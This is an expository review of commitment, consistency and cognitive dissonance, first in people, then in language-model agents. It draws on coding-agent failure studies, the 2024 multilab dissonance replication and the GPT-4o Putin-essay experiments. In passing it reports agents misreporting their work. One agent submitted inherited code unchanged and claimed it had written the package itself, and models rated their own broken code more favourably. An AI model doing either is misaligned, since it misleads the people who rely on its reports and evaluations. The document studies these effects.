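# Human commitment and consistency biases in language-model agents

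## What it means to find a human bias in a language model

People tend to bring their attitudes into line with what they have already done. Cognitive dissonance theory attributes this to discomfort at holding inconsistent thoughts, which moves people to change one of them. People also tend to keep to what they have agreed to, and research on commitment and consistency in persuasion studies how agreeing to one thing makes a person more likely to agree to the next. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Researchers now look for the same tendencies in language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn to write by training on large amounts of human text.

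A case from *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a finding could mean. The paper studies coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code until they declare a task finished. One agent had to repair a spacing fault in Matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. It reproduced the fault and, at step 5, read a piece of the code called SubFigure. At step 6 it wrongly concluded that the spacing must be handled elsewhere, in GridSpec, and searched there. The agent made its first edit at step 23, got its first explicit error message after that at step 31, and stopped at step 57 without fixing the fault.

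Because a model's output is partly random, Shen and colleagues could resume the run from any point and see whether it went differently. Of 32 runs resumed just before step 6, 9 repaired the fault, compared with none of the 32 resumed just after it. Yet the step changed no files. It only used up one of the agent's 100 steps and added text: a line of reasoning, a search command and the results.

Few failures are this clear-cut. Shen and colleagues traced 47 of this agent's failed runs. In 17 of them, the agent lost at least half of its chance of success at a single point, and in the other 30 it lost it more gradually. Still, in 35 of the 47, the most damaging step came no later than the agent's first edit, while it was still exploring.

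In *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern, which they call tunnel vision, in stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They tested agents on 120 real faults in software that runs across many machines. Of the 124 runs they could analyse, only 26 ended with the agent blaming files other than the first two it had opened. Two things weaken this evidence. Most of those runs used a setup that Jiang and colleagues tried only with two older models, and in 71 of the 80 successful runs the agent had nothing to revise because it had opened the right file at the start. In 17 of the 44 failed runs, the agent did move on to new files but was still wrong.

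### How earlier words become input

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It takes in all the text it can read at that moment, its context, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the context, and the model computes again. For a reply of three tokens to a text x, the probability is therefore a product:

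P(w₁w₂w₃ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × P(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂)

From the second factor on, the model's earlier output appears to the right of the bar, as part of the input the model predicts from. The model wrote the sentence about GridSpec at step 6, and from step 7 on that sentence was part of its input for as long as it stayed in the context.

Earlier text also makes later text more likely to have the same content or tone, whoever wrote it, an effect called carry-over from context here. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) first described its simplest form, *contextual entrainment*, in which a token that has already appeared in the prompt becomes more likely to come next, even if it is random. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same for whole sentences in 26 models. They measured the average log-probability per token of a sentence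 as a reply to a question, with and without that sentence earlier in the prompt. When "Paris is part of France" appears before a question about which country Tokyo is in, that sentence becomes more likely as the answer. So does the false sentence "Tokyo is part of France" if the prompt contains it. This happens even though nobody in the experiment has taken a position that they might want to defend. The effect shrinks as models get larger.

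Who appears to be speaking matters as well, and that goes back to how developers train these systems. In the first stage a model learns to predict the next token in books, news articles, code and forum discussions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that doing this well means modelling the people in the text, with their goals and habits. In the second stage developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce the replies they prefer. The result is a default persona, a helpful assistant whose lines the model supplies. (How a model might infer that character from what it has already said is a later subject.)

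In such a dialogue, markers show which passages belong to the user and which to the assistant, whose turns are the model's own. Because the markers are just text, an experimenter can write a passage, put it under the assistant's marker, and have the model continue as though it had written the passage itself.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how models judge their own work. They asked ten models to rate code changes and other actions for correctness or risk, placing the same item either in a user's turn in a fresh conversation or in the model's own turn. Ratings were often more favourable when the item was in the model's own turn. Telling the model that it had written the code typically changed ratings by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The effect of placement was strongest when the model had produced the item, and often faded when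 the text in its turn came from another source. Placement therefore affects ratings more than a statement of authorship does, and something recognisable in the text probably affects them too.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a command, the software runs it, the result joins the context, and the model writes the next command. Long jobs produce more text than the context can hold, so agents keep notes in files or have the model summarise the session and continue from the summary. In Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. This is sensible, but it can leave a conclusion in the context without the evidence for it. For example, a later session might start with a note that the fault is in GridSpec but without the search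 results that led to that note.

Stored conclusions influence later work. *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents playing medical specialists share a patient record. Early entries kept influencing later agents' reasoning even when newer evidence contradicted those entries. Hiding the entries from the later agents weakened the effect.

### Three strengths of analogy

Someone who says that a language model has a human bias may mean that it behaves as people do, that a similar process produces the behaviour, or that the behaviour has the same cause. People often switch between these meanings without noticing, although each requires different evidence.

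*Same behaviour* means that the model's output shifts as a person's would in a matching situation. To show this, an experimenter needs results from the task with and without the earlier act, and a human result from a comparable setup. The Matplotlib case supplies only the first. It compares the agent just before and just after one step, which is a better control than most anecdotes offer, but an experimenter can't return a programmer to the same point 32 times to run the matching human test. The nearest human evidence, that programmers who reuse existing work also tend to stay anchored to it, is a looser match. The resemblance is worth investigating, but it doesn't yet establish that the behaviour is the same.

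*Similar process* is the claim that the earlier act affects the later output through a mechanism like the human one. Matching outputs cannot settle this, because different mechanisms can produce the same output. One useful kind of evidence is an effect that appears and disappears under the same conditions in people and in models. Evidence can also come from inside the network. Liu and Chu added a switch to each attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, and found that turning off 2 to 4 per cent of the heads greatly weakened the influence of repeated sentences without hurting performance. This is good evidence about the mechanism, which has no obvious role for self-justification.

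Other evidence from inside models is more compatible with a human-like route. Marks and colleagues describe internal patterns that are active when a model reads about people being sycophantic or secretive. When researchers strengthen those patterns, the assistant itself becomes sycophantic or secretive. So training on human text can give a model machinery that it uses both to depict people and to produce the assistant's behaviour. In the same way, a model could have picked up something of how people stick to a position. This has to be shown separately for each bias, though, because a pattern for sycophancy is not evidence of one for commitment.

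Several processes could explain why the agent settled on GridSpec. One is carry-over from context. Another is that the agent stopped looking where the answer was, which can happen without any attachment to its first idea. Jiang and colleagues give an example from ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The bug report is mostly about the servers' voting procedure, so agents tend to narrow their search early to the folder that deals with voting. The faulty code is one folder up, so their later keyword searches cannot return it, and what they do find fits together into a coherent but wrong explanation. Shen and colleagues did not examine the model's internals in the Matplotlib case, so we don't know which process was at work. A simple first test would be to move the sentence from step 6 into a note from a colleague and resume the run another 32 times.

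*Same cause* is the strongest claim. It means that whatever drives the bias in people, such as discomfort at inconsistency or a wish to look consistent to oneself and others, also drives the model's behaviour. Evidence for it must include some sign of the cause other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Removing the cause while leaving the rest of the situation unchanged should then remove the effect. There is no such evidence for the Matplotlib agent.

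Some evidence also suggests that such a cause is unnecessary. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), researchers gave coding agents a plausible but false diagnosis. One agent accepted it despite having contrary evidence in front of it, and applied a useless repair. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started five agents from code that a different agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. The five agents had done none of the inherited work and had no record of committing to it. Yet in 59 to 88 per cent of the unsuccessful attempts at repository tasks, exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the beginning. Starting from clean code, the same agents passed 73 to 88 per cent of those tests. One agent submitted the inherited code unchanged and reported that it had written the package itself.

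Authorship may still contribute something, as the ratings that Khullar and colleagues collected suggest. But a general pull from earlier work can produce behaviour that looks very much like commitment, so an experiment has to subtract that pull before it can show anything more.

### Reasonable consistency and bias

It is still unclear whether the Matplotlib agent was biased. Sticking to a plan is usually right, since changing course discards work. Shen and colleagues reason that an agent should restart when a fresh attempt in the remaining steps is more likely to succeed than continuing. When they applied this rule to their measured runs, assuming it would leave successful runs alone, expected success on the affected tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by 0.07, because that also discarded runs that were going well. But the rule requires knowing the chances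 of success, which no working agent does, and tracing them through one run took 331 resumed attempts on average. An agent that continues on a failing path may therefore be making a reasonable choice given the information it has.

An earlier conclusion can also be evidence. If a summary has dropped the search results, a note naming GridSpec may be all that remains of a careful reading, and ignoring it would be foolish. A later section uses probability to work out how much weight such a note deserves. Trusting somebody else's work can be reasonable too. On the repository tasks, the typical code that Li and colleagues handed over already passed 98.4 per cent of the hidden tests, and nothing indicated to the agents that it was faulty. It was therefore reasonable to keep most of the code, but failing to check it against the original request is much harder to defend.

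Consistency is a bias when an earlier act shifts a later judgement more than the evidence in that act warrants. To detect this, an experimenter has to hold the evidence fixed and vary only the act. An agent's generous assessment of its own work is not enough to show the bias, because some of that generosity does not depend on who did the work. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, but that a separate agent brought in as a judge also starts out lenient toward model-written work.

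Khullar and colleagues' design avoids this problem because only the code's place in the conversation changes. It also allows a check on accuracy. When a model rated its code in a fresh conversation, a working change scored higher than a broken one about 99 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 92 per cent when the code was in the model's previous turn, and to 89 per cent when the model wrote and rated it in a single turn. Ratings rose more for broken changes than for working ones. If the model's authorship had carried useful information about quality, its ratings should have become more accurate rather than less.

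The corresponding comparison is missing for the Matplotlib agent. Of the 32 runs resumed from before step 6, 23 also failed, so what the agent had seen by then already misled most attempts, and turning to GridSpec may have been an ordinary mistake. But none of the runs resumed after that step recovered, and this needs explaining. If the files those runs later opened pointed to SubFigure, then a single early sentence outweighed better evidence, and "bias" is the right word. If the runs searched only for GridSpec, they may have been reasoning soundly from a bad sample.

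## Cognitive dissonance in humans and how well it replicates

Calling a model's behaviour humanlike requires an accurate account of what humans do, and psychologists still dispute part of that account for cognitive dissonance. The social psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory in 1957. For decades, much of its support came from induced-compliance experiments, in which researchers lead people to argue against their own view and then measure their attitude. Textbooks report that people's attitudes shift toward the position they argued, and shift further if they felt free to refuse. In 2024, the largest such experiment found that attitudes shifted but found no effect of freedom to refuse.

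### From inconsistency to a change of mind

Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, explained the theory in terms of expectations. Two pieces of knowledge are dissonant when knowing one would lead a person to expect the opposite of the other. Someone standing in the rain without cover expects to get wet, so staying dry would be dissonant. Expectations differ between people, so failure is dissonant for a very self-confident person but not for someone with a low opinion of themselves.

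Dissonance then motivates people to reduce it, much as hunger motivates them to eat, a comparison Festinger made. But resolving an inconsistency is usually harder than finding food, so people may live with dissonance for a long time.

*Cognitive Dissonance*, an open-textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes a man called Paul who condemns cruelty to animals while eating a steak. Paul could resolve the contradiction by giving up meat or by deciding that ethically farmed meat does animals no real harm. He could also justify the meal, for example by telling himself that he needs the protein, or decide that the contradiction isn't important.

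Some of these options are no longer available once a person has acted. Paul has already eaten the steak, and someone who has made a public statement often can't withdraw it. The easiest thing left to change is then the person's opinion, which is why so many experiments measure attitudes after an act that the participant can't undo.

The pressure to change depends on what other reasons the person had for acting. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, suggested that the amount of dissonance depends on the fraction

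D / (D + C)

where D adds up everything that clashes with the act and C everything that fits with it, including rewards and threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that telling a lie gives a D of 4. A small payment that adds 1 to C makes the fraction 4/5, or 0.8. A large payment that adds 12 makes it 4/16, or 0.25. The better-paid liar has less dissonance to reduce and should change their opinion less. Reinforcement theory, which was influential at the time, predicted the reverse. The formula comes with no way to measure D or C, however, so it predicts the direction of an effect and not its size.

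### One dollar and twenty dollars

Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction on 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then falsely explained that the study was about the effect of expectations, and that an assistant normally told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were. He said, also falsely, that the assistant had not come in, and offered the student $1 or $20 to fill in. Students in a control group received no such request.

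The next participant was actually a student the researchers had hired. When she said that a friend had found the experiment boring, most of the men assured her that it was interesting. Then, in what looked like a separate survey, an interviewer who did not know which group each man was in asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The mean rating was −0.45 in the control group and −0.05 in the $20 group. The $1 group's mean was +1.35, significantly higher than either of the others.

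Each of these means comes from only 20 men. Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded the data of 11 participants, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they were only saying otherwise because it was their job. Men like these may have disliked the tasks more than most, so leaving them out could have raised the $1 average.

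Festinger describes a second experiment with a similar result, in which Arthur Cohen of New York University paid people between 50 cents and $10 to write essays against their own opinion. The less they earned, the closer their later opinion came to the essay.

Varying the payment was a way to separate dissonance from a simpler explanation, self-persuasion. In earlier experiments by Irving Janis and Bert King, people who improvised a speech for a view they rejected moved toward it more than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers had persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Self-persuasion doesn't readily explain why the men paid $1 changed more than the men paid $20, since both groups had the same points to make.

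Researchers later varied choice instead of money. They reminded one group that it was free to refuse to write the essay and told another group to write it. Like the men paid $1, people who could have refused have no good outside reason for what they did. Dissonance theory therefore predicts a choice effect, in which the free group changes its attitude more. Because both groups write the same kind of essay, the arguments alone could not explain the difference.

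### What later versions require of a person

Elliot Aronson, a student of Festinger's, tied dissonance to the self-concept, or how people see themselves. In his version, the men paid $1 were troubled mainly by the clash between "I am an honest person" and "I misled a stranger for almost nothing", rather than the clash between "the task was dull" and "I said it was fun". A man who saw himself as a habitual liar would therefore have felt little dissonance.

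Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory also relies on self-image but makes consistency less important. Steele held that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and that they can repair a threat to this view in an unrelated part of life. People who have just written an essay they disagree with should therefore feel less need to change their attitude if they can affirm a value they care about, even though the inconsistency remains. Steele and Thomas Liu reported this result in 1983, but the evidence was slight. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists two of Steele and Liu's experiments, with about 13 and 6 people per group.

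In 1984, Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio moved the emphasis to consequences. In their version, dissonance arises only if a person feels responsible for a bad result they could have foreseen, and they feel responsible only if they acted freely. In the 1959 experiment, the bad result would be a stranger looking forward to a tedious hour. Buttlar and colleagues explain that, on this view, eating steak troubles Paul only if he feels he had a choice, believes that it harms animals and doesn't blame someone else.

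In 1996, Eddie Harmon-Jones and others challenged the claim that dissonance requires bad consequences, reporting attitude change without them. The two experiments that Sleegers and colleagues list from that article also had small groups, with 20 and 22 participants in total. The psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones argues in a commentary that if animals reduce dissonance, this favours Festinger's original theory over versions that focus on the self-concept.

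These versions make different demands of anyone, or anything, that is supposed to experience dissonance:

| Requirement | What the person needs | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | An unpleasant state that a change of mind can relieve | Festinger, Aronson, Steele, Cooper and Fazio |
| Self-image | A lasting view of oneself, for example as honest, that an act can threaten | Aronson, Steele |
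| Felt choice | A sense of having been free to refuse | Cooper and Fazio; for Festinger, pressure only adds a justification |
| Foreseen harm | An awareness that the act could have a bad result | Cooper and Fazio |

Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that requires none of the four. He suggested that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would.

### The 2024 replication

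In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the choice effect with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The journal approved the design and main analyses of this registered replication before the researchers collected data.

They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had ten students per group and found a very large effect, with a Cohen's d of 2.40. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

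In nearly all the laboratories, the new essay was about raising tuition fees. Most students had given their opinion in a survey at least a week earlier. In the laboratory, they read that a university committee already had enough arguments against the increase and now wanted arguments for it. The experimenter reminded a free-choice group that the task was voluntary, and its members agreed aloud and signed a form. An instructed group was told to begin. A neutral group, which was also free to refuse, wrote about other topics that future committees might look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write.

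Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had guessed the purpose of the study, among others. This left 3,822 for the comparison of attitudes after the essay and 2,724 for the comparison of changes since the survey. The group averages were:

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since survey | Uncomfortable (1–5) | Conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
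| Free-choice essay | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Instructed essay | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Neutral essay | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer (d = 0.77 between the free-choice and instructed groups) but made no significant difference to their attitudes. The effect was d = −0.03 for support after the essay (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04) and d = 0.02 for change since the survey (−0.07 to 0.11). These intervals are consistent with a very small choice effect, but not with one close to the averages of 0.51 and 0.81 that two earlier meta-analyses had found for induced compliance. Excluding students who hadn't followed the essay instructions made no material difference, and the results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

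Writing for the policy did have a modest effect on attitudes. The free-choice group was more favourable afterwards than the neutral group (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34) and had changed more since the survey (d = 0.31, interval 0.22 to 0.41). The free-choice group shifted by about one point between the two sessions, but the neutral group shifted by about half a point, so the essay can account for only the other half point. The essay writers still strongly opposed the policy, averaging 2.60 on a scale whose midpoint is 5.

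In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers said that the effect of the essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. Festinger would have predicted this effect, but so would Janis and King. Unlike the essay groups, the neutral group neither contradicted themselves nor spent five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees. Another group, made up of students with no firm opinion on fees, would have helped separate the two explanations, because they could have written the same arguments without contradicting themselves.

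The students' reports of their feelings don't resolve this. Those who wrote for the policy reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group, as dissonance theory requires. But if discomfort caused the attitude change, adjusting for it should have shrunk the gap between the free-choice and neutral groups. Instead the gap grew, from 0.46 points to 0.51 after adjusting for feeling uncomfortable and to 0.63 after adjusting for feeling conflicted. Within the free-choice group, students who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to the policy.

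A possible defence is that the students answered the questions about feelings after the question about attitude, so those who had changed their minds may already have felt better. Vaidis and colleagues also point out that they did not design the study to test the role of feelings. Even so, the largest dataset on induced compliance shows that discomfort and attitude change occur in the same situation, but not that one causes the other. The evidence for the cause discussed in the previous section is therefore incomplete even for humans.

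### The dispute over choice

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected in 2024 that the instructed group had not felt constrained enough. Its average rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale, so many of its members may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case both groups should change. Sleegers and colleagues answered by collecting 61 earlier studies that reported felt choice. The replication's average was high by comparison, but in nine of those studies the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers who ran them had still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory.

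The strength of this objection depends on how felt choice affects dissonance. If dissonance rises steadily with felt choice, a two-point difference on a nine-point scale should have produced some difference in attitudes. The objection is much stronger if dissonance reaches full strength once a person feels moderately free. Sleegers and colleagues note that theorists have disagreed for decades about which view is right.

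Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, instead of by group. Students who wrote for the policy moved toward it only if they reported high freedom. That fits the theory, but those feelings weren't randomly assigned. Sleegers and colleagues reply that a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be less likely to change their mind. They add that the relationship was reversed in the neutral group, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

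Pauer, Linne and Erb also suspect that people's experience of choice has changed. Modern consent forms stress that taking part is voluntary, and people now make a token choice whenever they accept a website's cookies. Sleegers and colleagues grant that this could have weakened the manipulation, but note that researchers were still publishing studies with similar procedures in 2018 and 2019.

Other objections concern the procedure. The students did an unrelated task before the essay, which might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people have nearly always been doing something else beforehand, so an effect this fragile would rarely occur in ordinary life. Students might also have blamed their unease on the pandemic, but that should have removed the effect of the essay as well.

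In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones mainly object to the choice of experiment to replicate. Croyle and Cooper's 1983 article reported two studies, and only one found the predicted change in attitude. The criticism is fair, but it also weakens the earlier evidence. If a standard version of the procedure worked only half the time for the people who devised it, the choice effect was less dependable than textbooks implied.

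The older studies as a group have the same problem. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 studies that varied choice and used an essay. The average group had about 17 people, and none of the studies was preregistered. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology (d = 0.43), and none of the 104 had that many.

With 17 people per group, a standard test would detect an effect of 0.43 only about one time in five, and a difference would have to reach roughly 0.7 to be significant. If journals prefer significant results, the published effects from studies of this size will be large even when the true effect is small or absent. One well-powered null result can therefore reasonably outweigh many positive results from small studies, though it doesn't prove that the choice effect is zero.

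### Rating, choosing and rating again

In another type of dissonance experiment, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. On Festinger's account, the rejected item's good points are dissonant with the decision to reject it, so people play them down.

Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the ratings can spread apart in this way without anyone changing their mind. Ratings are noisy, so two items with the same score are rarely liked exactly equally, and the choice reveals which one the person prefers. Suppose someone gives two records the same score but really likes one of them a point more, and picks that one 80 per cent of the time. If the new ratings are correct on average, the chosen record will now come out ahead by

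0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 points

although the person's liking for both records is what it always was. As Johansson (2013) explains, the choice makes it more likely that a chance difference between the two ratings will run in the same direction as the choice.

The usual remedy is a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. This group's ratings will also spread apart, so only the extra spread among people who chose between the two ratings can be an effect of choosing. Older studies without this control cannot show how much of the spread came from choosing. The same is true of studies of language models, whose ratings also vary from one run to the next.

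This objection applies less to an experiment by Jon Jecker at Stanford, which Festinger describes. High school girls rated 12 hit records and chose one of two as a gift, knowing they had a slight chance of getting both. Some rated the records again after receiving only the one they had chosen, some after receiving both, and some while still waiting to find out. All of them had made a choice, so Chen and Risen's artefact should have raised the chosen record's rating in all three groups. Festinger reports a large spread among the girls who got one record and almost none in the other two groups. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain that difference, but the result is old and would need repeating with a large sample.

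### The human baseline

The replication tested one procedure, and Sleegers and colleagues agree that it does not refute dissonance theory. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point to thousands of experiments that used other methods. In one, Christians who believed an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards reported stronger faith in his divinity. A large number of studies is not enough on its own, because such studies have often been small and selectively published. But better tests are appearing. Buttlar and colleagues mention a successful registered replication of work on the "meat paradox", the conflict in people like Paul who care about animals but eat them.

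The most secure human result to compare with a model's behavior is the modest effect from the essay studies. People who argue for a policy they dislike end up about half a point less opposed to it, on a nine-point scale, than people who write about something else. A model that also shifts after writing such an essay would be behaving as people do. But the human shift may come from the arguments rather than from discomfort, and carry-over from context could produce a similar shift in a model.

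The choice effect is a much less secure benchmark. *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o shifts more when it has ostensibly chosen which essay to write. Eddie Harmon-Jones, a co-author of that work, and Cindy Harmon-Jones suggest that this may be the best proof that humans show the effect, because the model must have got it from humans. But psychology textbooks have described the choice effect as fact for half a century, and a model that learned from them could reproduce it whether or not people behave that way.

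## Whether language models show cognitive dissonance

The best-known test for dissonance in a language model is an induced-compliance experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved toward the position it had just argued, and they moved further when the prompt offered a choice of essay. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self. Their critics accept that the ratings moved but reject this conclusion.

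### Essays about Putin

Study 1 consisted of 150 conversations. In 100 of them, the researchers told the model that they were collecting essays of about 600 words portraying Putin as a good or a bad leader, and that it could "freely choose which type of essay to write". They also said they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. The students in the 2024 replication read a similar request. In the other 50, the control group, the model wrote about the normal distribution.

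The researchers then introduced what they said was an unrelated task and told the model to base its answers on its "true perceptions" of Putin, not on the essay. Otherwise, a request for a pro-Putin essay might have led the model to give favorable ratings to match the researchers' apparent views. The model rated Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another. Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into one score, measured in standard deviations from the average of all the conversations.

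The mean score was +1.04 after a pro-Putin essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after an anti-Putin essay. The pro-Putin and anti-Putin groups differed by a Cohen's d of 3.78.

Lehr and colleagues acknowledged that carry-over from context could explain this. In Study 2 they therefore varied choice, with 900 conversations in six groups of 150. Half the conversations used the earlier prompts. In the other half, the prompt told the model which essay it must write and ended with a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The mean scores were:

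| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against (Cohen's d) | 3.23 | 4.18 |

The choice effect was large after essays for Putin (d = 0.98) and small after essays against him (d = 0.25). The smaller effect is not statistically significant if only the model's numerical answers count (p = 0.07). The main analysis averaged those numbers with the model's verbal answers because the two sometimes disagreed. For example, the model might call Putin "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, and then give him 3.5.

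The choice wording slightly raised ratings of Putin even after an essay on the normal distribution, which explains the lopsidedness. Relative to the matching control group, choice added 0.29 standard deviations to the effect of an essay for Putin and 0.27 to the effect of an essay against him. But the gap between those two essay groups was 2.32 standard deviations with a choice and 1.76 when the researchers ordered the essay, so about three quarters of the shift didn't depend on choice.

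Writing an essay seems to have shifted GPT-4o's ratings two or three times as much as it shifts people's, although the standardized effects differ about tenfold. In the 2024 replication, the effect on students was a d of about 0.3, while the essays for Putin had an effect of 2.75 on GPT-4o. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt vary less than students from many countries, which inflates d, so raw scale points give a fairer comparison. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that, under free choice, ratings after the pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays differed by 1.5 points for his leadership and 2 points for his effect on Russia. If the control group's ratings were about midway between the two, one essay shifted the ratings by an eighth to a sixth of the scale's range, compared with about a sixteenth for the students.

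The sample size can also mislead, because all 900 conversations were runs of one system, GPT-4o, rather than separate participants. They show quite precisely how it responded to six prompts in the autumn of 2024 but are much weaker evidence about other prompts or models. In pilot runs, its opinion of Putin had seemed to vary between accounts and from day to day, so the researchers ran one conversation from each group on the same account and day. Harvard reports that essays about the Chinese president Xi Jinping and the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi confirmed the result.

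Lehr and colleagues also considered whether offering a choice had produced better, and therefore more influential, essays. They had another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays for the writer's apparent view of Putin, positivity, clarity and how satisfying the argument was. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* that the essays differed slightly. Adjusting for the four ratings barely changed the choice effect.

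That makes essay quality an unlikely explanation, but four scores can't measure everything about a 600-word text. A stricter test would swap the essays, putting those written without a choice into conversations that offered one, and vice versa. If the ratings still depended on whether the prompt offered a choice, the essays could not be the cause.

### From a choice effect to a self

The inference to selfhood has five steps:

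1. GPT-4o's ratings shift toward the essay it has written.
2. Carry-over from context could cause such a shift, but it would be equally strong whether or not the model had a choice.
3. The shift was stronger with a choice, and better essays don't account for this. Something other than carry-over must therefore contribute.
4. In people, choice matters because the change of attitude depends on a self. Every major theory of the effect needs one, at least as a point of reference.
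5. GPT-4o therefore has a functional analogue of a self, together with the beginnings of a drive toward consistency.

Lehr and colleagues do not think that GPT-4o is conscious or has free will. They consider mimicry of human characteristics the most likely explanation, and they say that nobody yet knows how closely the process resembles the human one. Still, they write that a choice effect "logically implies that such an agent must exist", if only as a reference point. Their evidence for this claim about process is entirely behavioural.

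The weakest step is the assumption that carry-over would be the same with or without choice. Carry-over depends on the words in the context, and the two sets of prompts use different words. The orders include "must" and "I insist" and say three times which essay is wanted. The offers of choice mention both kinds of essay, give a reason for needing one of them and ask more politely. Several things therefore changed along with choice, although Lehr and colleagues describe everything else as constant.

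Choice could also matter without any drive toward consistency. An essay is better evidence of its writer's opinions if the writer could have taken the other side, so praise of Putin written after "I insist" is weak evidence of what its writer thinks. A model trained on human text would plausibly learn this difference, because it helps predict what the same speaker will say next. GPT-4o would then be using the prompt to infer what sort of speaker it is continuing. That inference involves a point of reference, so it is compatible with the most modest reading of "a functional analogue of a self", but it doesn't require the model to defend or repair anything.

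The model's ratings moved less after "I insist", even though that wording expresses the stronger wish. This is evidence against the explanation that the model was only giving the ratings the researchers seemed to want, because the ratings should then have moved at least as far.

The claim that choice effects in people always depend on a self is also doubtful, since Festinger's original theory did not require a self-image. Even if the claim were true, other systems could show the same pattern for other reasons.

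Also, no one looked for discomfort, which separates dissonance from other pressures toward consistency. Lehr and colleagues changed "cognitive consistency" in the preprint's title to "cognitive dissonance" for publication, but the earlier wording fits the evidence better.

### The argument over who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, disputed that writing the essay had persuaded the model. They repeated Study 1 on the chat website, through an API, and with the whole exchange in a single block of text, labelled to show who had written what. In each version, either the model wrote the essay or the user's message supplied it. The ratings followed the essay's position in all three versions, whoever had written it.

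This is strong evidence that the basic shift does not require the model to act, and so does not require a conflict between an act and an opinion. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of choice. Cummins and colleagues repeated the study in which every Putin prompt offered a choice, and Lehr and colleagues had already acknowledged that carry-over might explain that study. A general effect of essays explains the three quarters of the gap that appeared when the model was ordered to write, but it does not settle what caused the remaining quarter.

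Cummins and colleagues also go too far in denying that the model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. In the experiments described earlier, Khullar and colleagues found that models often judged the same code more favourably when it appeared in their own turn.

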